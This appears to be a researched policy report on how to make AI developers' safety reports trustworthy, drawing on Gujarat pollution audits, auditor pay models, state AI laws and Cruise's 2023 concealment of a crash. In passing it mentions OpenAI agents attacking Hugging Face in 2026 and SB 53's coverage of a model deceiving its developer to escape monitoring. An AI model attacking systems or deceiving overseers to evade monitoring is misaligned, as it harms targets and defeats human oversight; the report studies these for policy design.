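- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

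Near the end, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system, which the auditors there didn't expect. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Reporting very low pollution instead might have attracted attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

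The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for smoke particles, while the back-checks found 14% there. Better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it.

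Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant was just over the limit.

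The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but two findings suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks both mattered. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, and audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately even at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who wasn't checked could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and if auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

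They tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the improvement could fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### From chimneys to AI models

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. A Gujarat team with a full load of 15 plants loses about 7% of its work if one drops it, whereas an AI auditor with five clients loses 20%. Random assignment also protects less when only three organisations can do the job, because a developer can stay on good terms with all three. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market may give auditors more reason to protect their reputations, but they add that recent US history suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

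Measuring accuracy is harder as well. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but Heron's score depends on how hard the tester tries. If an auditor and a back-checker both find that Heron can complete 14 of 100 hacking tasks, both may have tested it weakly. A bonus for matching the back-checker could make this worse, since an auditor that expected a lazy back-check would try less hard itself. The auditor should therefore lose pay only if the back-checker gets Heron to complete more tasks than the auditor did, such as 40, and not if it gets Heron to complete fewer, such as 10.

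The stakes are also much larger than in Gujarat, where the gap between the best and worst pay was about $350 per audit. Heron's approval is worth $3 billion, and even a thousandth of that, $3 million, is more than many auditors would charge for the review. A developer could also influence an auditor without a bribe, by offering consulting work, jobs or computing time. Central payment would do little unless the rules also limited such offers.

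Some of this dependence is already visible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, published by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the attacking agents. An investigator that needs such gifts can't easily risk offending the giver, though this doesn't make METR's findings wrong. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small organisations that are vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

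### Paying for vigilance

A government could pay the checkers itself, but it would still have to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two answers in a model of private regulators that oversee competing AI companies. A regulator can be careful or careless. Being careful costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless regulator never catches one. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide how safe to be.

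Under the first scheme, a bounty, the government pays a regulator 1.2 when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under the second, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, every regulator receives 1.2 but must return the payment if it misses an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's average profit.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
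|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe whatever the regulator does | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe whatever the regulator does | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. A careful regulator deters the companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty, but it still pays for its own care. It would do better to be careless, and then the companies would become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there is still nobody to catch. The vigilant payment makes care the better choice, because when the companies behave safely, a careful regulator keeps its money and a careless one has to return it.

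The vigilant payment has its own weaknesses. If companies would be safe anyway, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators can become complacent. If companies are unsafe whatever happens, a payment of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of care, because the regulator keeps it only by catching both of two competing companies. In simulations, many but not all regulators became careful where their care would change what companies did. Very generous payments also led regulators to slow companies down when the risks were low.

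The scheme also assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something, an assumption Bova and colleagues don't relax. If the government discovers only a fraction d of the misses, a careless regulator expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − d), so being careful earns more only if d is above 83%. If the government back-checked 20% of the work, as in Gujarat, and each back-check exposed any miss, the payment would have to exceed five times the cost of care. The scheme would not work if the government relied on a catastrophe to reveal the misses.

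The simulations have 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful rivals. Bova and colleagues concede that large AI companies may plan ahead instead of imitating each other. In the model, the regulators' profits also don't depend on attracting clients, so a careful regulator never loses business to a careless one.

### Verifiers that developers choose

The main worry about the leading proposals for private oversight is that checkers could lose business for being careful. Hadfield and Clark call their version regulatory markets. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer. American bills call a similar body an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

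Supporters of private verification argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers could hire experts and compete to invent better tests. Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation, favours mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom staff member, compares verification to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises.

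The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under these proposals, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer would lose money by underestimating the risk.

Supporters can answer that the state would set the standard and could withdraw a verifier's licence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* prefers standards for outcomes because they fix what counts as safe enough, not just how to measure it. But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate that the state could take away and measured against fixed legal limits, and they still falsified nearly three readings in ten. A fixed outcome is even harder to enforce when nobody can observe it before release, as with the chance of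 a catastrophe, so in practice the verifier's judgment would decide whether a system met the standard.

Developers can defeat a licensing system by shopping around, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with a 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe Heron. A developer that quietly tries all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, if their mistakes are independent. This is the same problem as repeated private testing, and registration would help too. Before the work began, a developer would have to tell the state which verifier it had hired, and the verifier would have to report even if the developer ended the contract.

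Insurance has an advantage because a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes. The Institute for Law and AI points to car insurers, which offer safety training and monitor driving because they gain from fewer accidents. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't currently see which models their customers use, how they govern them or whether the safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers would therefore also need verifiers to check their customers' AI safeguards.

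Two other problems would remain even with perfect access. If a policy covers $1 billion of the $50 billion in harm that Heron might cause, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. The developer will also tend to buy from the most optimistic insurer. If five insurers honestly estimate the chance of disaster at 6% to 14%, the one at 6% can offer the lowest premium. Still, a verifier that worked for an insurer would at least have a client that wanted an accurate estimate of the risk its policy covered.

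### What an auditor needs besides access

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of review. At the higher levels, auditors would get deeper access, which could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company might show some material only on its premises and only to part of the audit team. The public would get a summary or an edited report, while the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would see everything.

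Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, and to choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions fail. This would be especially useful between gates. An approval of Heron for 2,500 vetted customers might depend on certain filters and a certain level of monitoring, and it would expire if the developer changed either before general release.

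They are less definite about who should pay auditors. They say that alternatives to payment by the company urgently need exploring, but they don't recommend a specific one. They do call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002. Such a body could run the back-checks that made a difference in Gujarat.

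Donations are one alternative. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote these audits. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives of those companies. Donations free an auditor from developers' fees, but by Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $13 million would pay for at most 13 second-level audits.

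### The rules so far

A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in January 2028 and covers frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site.

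The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety. A reviewer would therefore have to rely on the developer's judgment about what to hide, although the developer must normally describe and justify each redaction.

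The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer writes that framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The audit also isn't tied to any stage of a model's development or release. If the auditor reports each December, a model released in January could be on sale for eleven months before an audit covered it. Developers must also assess the risks from internal use and send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months, but they write the summaries themselves.

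California's approach is closer to a test before release. The Institute for Law and AI's essay describes the state's SB 813 as having failed, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must certify verification organisations that will be able to test frontier models before release. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Developers can use certification and registration to identify credible checkers, but they still choose which one to hire.

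Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations. According to the institute's essay, a certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. This gives developers a reason to seek certification, but the benefit comes after someone has been harmed and sued. At a review gate, the certificate would matter only if a reviewer chose to rely on it.

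The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that the House received in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk. The verifiers would report to federal overseers, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding, but the developer would still typically choose and pay them. If something like it became law, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal audit requirements were at least about as strict.

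On 29 September 2026, six of the companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

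Embedded evaluators could be valuable at the gates before training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see. But they would work every day among the people they were judging. If the company had invited them voluntarily, it could ask them to leave, and it would control who did the checking, who paid and who read the findings. A reviewer could put more weight on the evaluators' reports if their contracts guaranteed access for a fixed term and let them send findings to the reviewer without the company's permission.

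### The same auditor at every gate

A model like Heron passes through several gates, so someone has to decide whether one auditor should review it at all of them. An auditor that stays learns where the company keeps its logs, which engineers answer candidly and which concerns from the last review remain unresolved. But lock-in can affect auditors as well as developers. The auditor comes to depend on the fees, and at the later gates it is reviewing its own earlier work. If it finds a problem at the second gate that was already there at the first, it has to explain why it missed it.

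Suppose a returning auditor has a 30% chance of finding a problem that Heron's developer has hidden, while a newcomer has a 20% chance. If embarrassment leads the returning auditor to report only half of what it finds, its chance of exposing the problem falls to 15%. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, it was worthwhile for the developer to report a problem only if it faced at least a 20% chance of detection. The newcomer just meets that threshold, while the returning auditor falls short despite knowing more. The returning auditor would have to report more than two-thirds of what it found to be the better choice.

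Gujarat's experience suggests that forced rotation, the usual remedy, achieves little alone. The old system there already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, but firms still wanted work from other plants, and a reputation for leniency helped them get it. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator supported mandatory rotation for company auditors in 2002, but Congress left it out of that year's reforms.

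Rotation also takes up more time when the client is complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would at a frontier AI company. If an outside evaluator has 20 business days for a test and spends ten of them learning the company's systems, only half its time is left for testing. Rotation may not even end the relationship. If there are three qualified auditors and the auditor changes with each new model, the first would return for the fourth model and so would have good reason to part on friendly terms.

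The developer's power to dismiss an auditor probably matters more than how long the auditor serves. An auditor that earns $1 million per gate and has three gates left stands to lose $3 million if the developer can replace it after an unfavorable report. The pressure to soften reports is therefore greatest at the first gate, where a warning would be most useful. An outside body could remove most of this pressure by appointing one auditor for all of Heron's gates, barring the developer from dismissing it, and barring the auditor from working on the developer's next model.

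The auditor would still have its earlier approvals to defend. Before general release, a second auditor could repeat a random part of the first one's work and review its unresolved questions. With the numbers above, the two together would have a 32% chance of exposing the hidden problem if they worked independently. The first auditor would probably also report more of what it found, since the second might find it anyway. It should be able to correct an earlier approval without penalty before the second auditor arrives. Finding enough qualified people for the second review is likely to be harder than paying them.

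## Penalties, liability and reports after release

An auditor may see a model for a few weeks, but the public can use it for years, so public use can reveal problems that every gate missed, including ones the developer knew about and left out of its report. A developer that expects this has a reason to report truthfully before release. That reason is stronger the more likely it is that a concealed problem will cause harm, that someone will report the harm, and that investigators will trace it back to the concealed result.

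Suppose a hidden flaw in Heron has a 50% chance of causing visible harm, people report 60% of such harms, and investigators trace half of the reported harms to the flaw. The chance of exposure is then 15%. In the earlier example, the honesty condition required at least a 30% chance of exposure for a developer that had already earned half the value of approval. If the reporting and tracing rates both rose to 80%, the chance of exposure would be 32%, slightly above that minimum.

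If a flaw has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, even perfect reporting and tracing can't raise the chance of exposure above 1%. For flaws that rarely cause harm, the pressure has to come from inspections, staff who speak up, or recorded near misses.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, and limited liability means its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Suppose again that Heron has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. If the developer is fully liable but has only $20 billion in assets, it expects to pay $2 billion instead of $5 billion. It will release Heron to earn $3 billion, although a developer that could pay in full would not. If victims can trace the harm to Heron only half the time, the expected payment falls to $1 billion.

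The developer also gains nothing by making a disaster smaller, unless it can bring the damage below $20 billion. Halving the damage to $25 billion would still bankrupt it.

Limited liability also weakens the penalty for concealment. If the developer reports honestly and the disaster happens, it owes $50 billion but pays only the $20 billion it has. A court might add a $5 billion fine if the report was false, but the developer would still pay $20 billion. For the largest harms, the state therefore has to penalize false reporting before the harm occurs, while the company still has money to lose. It could also punish the executives who signed the report, since a prison sentence doesn't depend on the company's assets.

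### A smaller, certain penalty for coming forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a regulator should reduce the penalty for someone who confesses. In their model, a person who breaks a rule faces an inspection with probability p and pays a sanction s if the inspector finds out. Someone who confesses pays r and avoids the inspection. Confessing is worthwhile if

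**r ≤ p × s.**

If a regulator inspects 30% of companies and the penalty for breaking a rule is $100 million, it should charge companies that confess just under $30 million. Breaking the rule then costs about the same on average as it would without the option to confess, so violations will not increase. The regulator also doesn't have to inspect companies that confess. If 100 of 1,000 companies have broken the rule and all of them confess, it needs 270 inspections instead of 300. Violators who dislike risk also prefer the certain payment.

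The right discount depends on what the regulator already knows. If inspectors miss one violation in five, the charge has to fall to $24 million. Once an investigation has raised the chance of detection to 80%, the charge can rise to $80 million. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend a large discount for confessing before the authorities have much evidence and a small one afterwards. They thought actual discounts were often too small to persuade people to confess.

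An AI developer that reports a problem usually has to fix it too. In the earlier example, approval was worth 100, the penalty for concealment was 50, and repairs and delay cost 30. With a 25% chance of detection, hiding the problem costs 37.5 on average, which is a quarter of the combined value of the approval and the penalty. Reporting already costs 30 in repairs and delay, so the penalty for a reported problem can be at most 7.5. A regulator that considered only the fine would set it at 12.5, a quarter of 50, which would raise the total cost of reporting to 42.5 and give the developer a reason to hide the problem.

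Kaplow and Shavell also list reasons why people stay silent under a sensible scheme. Some don't know they have broken a rule, some underestimate the penalty, and some have good reason to think nobody will catch them. A company in the last group that faces only a 10% chance of detection won't confess if it must then pay $30 million. A charge of $10 million would persuade it to confess, but every other company could then pay $10 million too, and breaking the rule would cost them a third of what it did before.

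Kaplow and Shavell's model caps the sanction at the wrongdoer's wealth, which they assume is at least as large as the harm. Their case for self-reporting still holds without that assumption. However, Heron's developer could lose only $20 billion, even though the harm is $50 billion, so it would compare any discount for reporting with the $20 billion.

### Why a regulator might forgive an incident

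Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports promptly can avoid a fine or the suspension of a flying licence. The protection covers inadvertent violations but not crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before it publishes reports. The FAA gives up some penalties to hear about errors that hurt nobody and that it would probably never discover otherwise.

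*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar system for AI after comparing 11 American reporting systems for drugs, vehicles, aircraft and computer security. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Developers and users could voluntarily report lesser harms. A developer that reported promptly and openly would be protected from punitive enforcement unless it had been wilfully negligent.

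The short list is there because vague duties produce many trivial reports, which make the serious ones easy to miss. The safe harbour is there because a report can bring lawsuits, closer scrutiny and bad publicity. Gailmard and colleagues credit confidential reporting with a better safety culture in aviation, but acknowledge that voluntary systems miss many events even when reporters have legal protection. Aviation is also a favourable case, because a pilot shares the danger with the passengers and seldom pays to fix the aircraft, whereas an AI company that reports a flaw may have to withdraw its main product.

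Fining developers for the incidents they report can penalize careful developers more than careless ones. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year. One monitors its system closely and reports 80, and the other reports 20. A fine of $1 million per reported incident would cost the careful developer $80 million and the careless one $20 million. The regulator could instead fine the same amount only for unreported incidents, and leave victims free to sue both developers. If 30% of the unreported incidents came to light, the careful developer would pay $6 million in fines and the careless one $24 million.

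Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the system, a limitation that Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. Ten failures are alarming in a thousand uses but may not be in a billion.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses as well as harms. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection of over 2,000 reports, covers only harms that have occurred. The paper's main incentive is reciprocity, meaning that a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. Commercially sensitive details would go to governments alone. This gives a developer a reason to join but little reason to be thorough, because a few harmless reports might be enough to qualify.

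### California's permits for driverless cars

California has approved self-driving cars in stages for years, and one company's conduct after a crash shows how penalties work there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may carry passengers. Companies largely certify for themselves that their vehicles are ready for the next permit.

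The best-known evidence from the first stage was the disengagement count, the number of times the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. Companies had to report it every year, and newspapers ranked them by miles per disengagement. Critics, including Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of the driverless-car company Cruise, had good reasons to distrust it. A company could improve its figure by driving on quiet roads, and it had some discretion over which takeovers to count. The ranking also gave safety drivers a reason to wait a little longer before intervening.

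Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, began carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for rides in June 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to expand its paid service to the whole city, at all hours. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

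### The collision of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and didn't detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

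By then, Cruise's vehicles had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Those miles had never included a person under the car, so they provided no evidence of how the software would behave in that situation.

The fullest account of the next day is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging in a message at 3:45 a.m., and leaders discussed it in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. It appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from the preparation for a federal briefing. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met any regulator.

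Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. They decided to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and to "let the video speak for itself", and nobody planned to mention the dragging aloud.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 3 October, 10:05 a.m. | Tried to play the full video over a poor connection | Any spoken account of the dragging |
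| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m. | Tried to play the full video, then sent a copy the same day | The dragging, which didn't play in the meeting and which two written reports left out |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Says it tried to play the full video, though a forensic review couldn't establish which version it used | Any spoken account of the dragging, which the DMV says it learned of from another agency |
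| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A telephone call, in which Cruise says it offered the video and the CPUC's analyst says it didn't | The dragging, until Cruise supplied the video on 19 October with a written account that still omitted it |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Played the full video several times without trouble | Nothing important, because they saw the dragging and asked about it |
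| Journalists | A 21-second video that ended before the Cruise car hit her | The dragging |

Cruise passed up several chances to correct the record, which looks like a case of lock-in. Shortly after the NHTSA and DMV meetings, its engineers presented a detailed analysis of the dragging to the company's leaders, who didn't contact either agency about it. Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA had to include a written description of what happened after the crash, but both that report and the ten-day report left out the dragging.

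An investigator hired by a company may uncover the facts and still judge the company's conduct leniently. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm hadn't interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covered none of GM's internal discussions. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

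### The permit and the fines

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave both unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation as grounds, and set no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage.

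The fines came later. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine from the CPUC and had offered $75,000.

| Date | Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

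NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports had omitted the dragging. Under the consent order, Cruise also checked its earlier crash reports and amended four of them. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of their three-year agreement during that period. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* credits the company with a thorough internal investigation, the release of its findings and the departure of the employees responsible. Cruise offered this cooperation after learning that the government had opened an investigation, and Kaplow and Shavell would allow only a small reduction in the penalty at that point.

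The three fines total $2,112,500, about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits immediately stopped the service in Cruise's main city. Within days Cruise had halted driverless operations everywhere, and it later recalled all 950 of its driverless systems. In December 2023 it cut 24% of its staff.

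Losing the permits clearly mattered more than the fines, but it doesn't explain the whole collapse. Cruise chose to stop in other states, where it still had permission, while NHTSA was investigating. Robotaxis were also expensive, and GM had other uses for the money. The DMV suspended the permits on two grounds, so we can't tell how much of the suspension was a penalty for poor disclosure. Even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it might have lost its permits because the car had behaved dangerously.

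The threat of losing a permit didn't make Cruise candid, even though concealment was almost certain to fail. Federal officials had a copy of the video within hours, and city officials watched it that afternoon. Under the honesty condition, a company that weighed the consequences would have reported everything. Cruise's leaders seem not to have weighed them, because they were tired, alarmed and arguing about headlines. A form with the question "Did the vehicle move after the first impact?" might have worked better than a larger fine, since somebody would have had to answer yes or lie outright.

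The case also shows the value of having several agencies that share information. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, so regulators could check an account that had misled one of them against what the others had seen.

California still uses the three permits, and the DMV can suspend them immediately for danger or misrepresentation. In April 2025 the DMV set out to replace the disengagement count with reports of system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, and to require a minimum test mileage at each stage. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV, which gives the regulator a record written by the police instead of the company.

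### The duties of AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and all penalize false statements. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds detailed reporting deadlines.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
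| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | The attorney general can sue over false statements | The Commission can fine incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and between 2 and 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
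| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the gravest risks, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No special protection, though general state employment law applies | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, which includes contractors and former staff |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

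The EU's rule against incomplete answers fits the Cruise case best. Cruise's report to NHTSA misled by omission, and the EU rule would cover that without anyone having to show that the rest of the report was misleading. But the rule applies only when the Commission has requested information. SB 53's good faith exception protects a company that was sincerely optimistic. It may also protect one that deliberately avoided learning too much, though a court could decide that its ignorance wasn't reasonable.

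Many near misses don't have to be reported under SB 53, because most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. None of the three laws offers a fixed reduction in penalties for confessing, of the kind Kaplow and Shavell describe, or immunity like that given to pilots who report incidents.

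Whistleblowers can reveal things that incidents and logs would not. If 100 people know about a concealed result and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 63%. With ten people, it is below 10%. But colleagues under the same pressure don't act independently. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and the DMV still learned of it from another agency.

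SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an altered test score would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A contractor, like the one who photographed the trail of blood behind the Cruise car, might have even less protection. The EU's directive covers more people, but protection from dismissal doesn't compensate a whistleblower whom no other AI company will hire.

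Regulators have had little time for enforcement. New York can't fine anyone under the RAISE Act until 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's attorney general has had enforcement powers for nine months. By early October 2026, neither the attorney general nor the Commission appeared to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws, despite serious incidents at AI companies that year.

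### A fine against an earlier launch

SB 53's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals less than 18 hours of its revenue. For a larger company the fine is trivial. Anthropic's reported computing commitments of $518 billion over ten years average about $142 million a day, so $1 million would cover about ten minutes of that spending.

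Suppose Heron's $3 billion arrives evenly over a year. Launching one month earlier is then worth $250 million, if a competitor would otherwise take those sales. A developer that gained the month by leaving out a bad result would profit even if it were certain to pay the fine. The attorney general might count each false statement as a separate violation, but would need 250 violations to cancel the gain.

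Fines deter hiding even less when repairs are expensive. The honesty condition assumed that a developer caught hiding a result would lose its approval as well as pay a penalty, but SB 53 gives California no approval to withdraw. Repairs and delay cost Heron $900 million, so hiding a result would save it money even if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would equal $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion, but the expected fine would be that high only if the Commission were certain to discover the hidden result and impose the maximum.

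Europe's stronger threat is the Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. This power resembles the DMV's over Cruise, and it puts Heron's European revenue at risk. American developers also risk lawsuits and lost customers, which could cost a company that sells to banks and hospitals far more than any fine in the table.

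## How AI companies' own gates have worked

Most of these legal powers are new, and few let a government refuse a launch, so at nearly every gate in 2026 the reviewers were executives or directors of the company that built the model. They can learn more than a regulator could because they can question the engineers in person, but their company also earns revenue from the models they approve.

### From the test team to the decision

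Suppose a tester at Heron's developer finds that the model can break into a well-defended network. She decides whether the result is real or a fault in the test. Her manager decides whether to report it now or wait for another run. A safety committee decides which safeguards are needed, and the chief executive decides whether to move the launch date. Even if nobody lies, if the tester, the manager and the committee each pass on the full warning 80% of the time, it reaches the chief executive only about half the time.

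OpenAI's review process starts with two thresholds, High and Critical, set in its *Preparedness Framework v2*. The company won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. It reports to OpenAI's leadership and a safety committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025).

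In that comparison, Anthropic sends high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which goes for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The wording doesn't specify which council must approve the plan, so a team could in principle take it to the one most likely to say yes.

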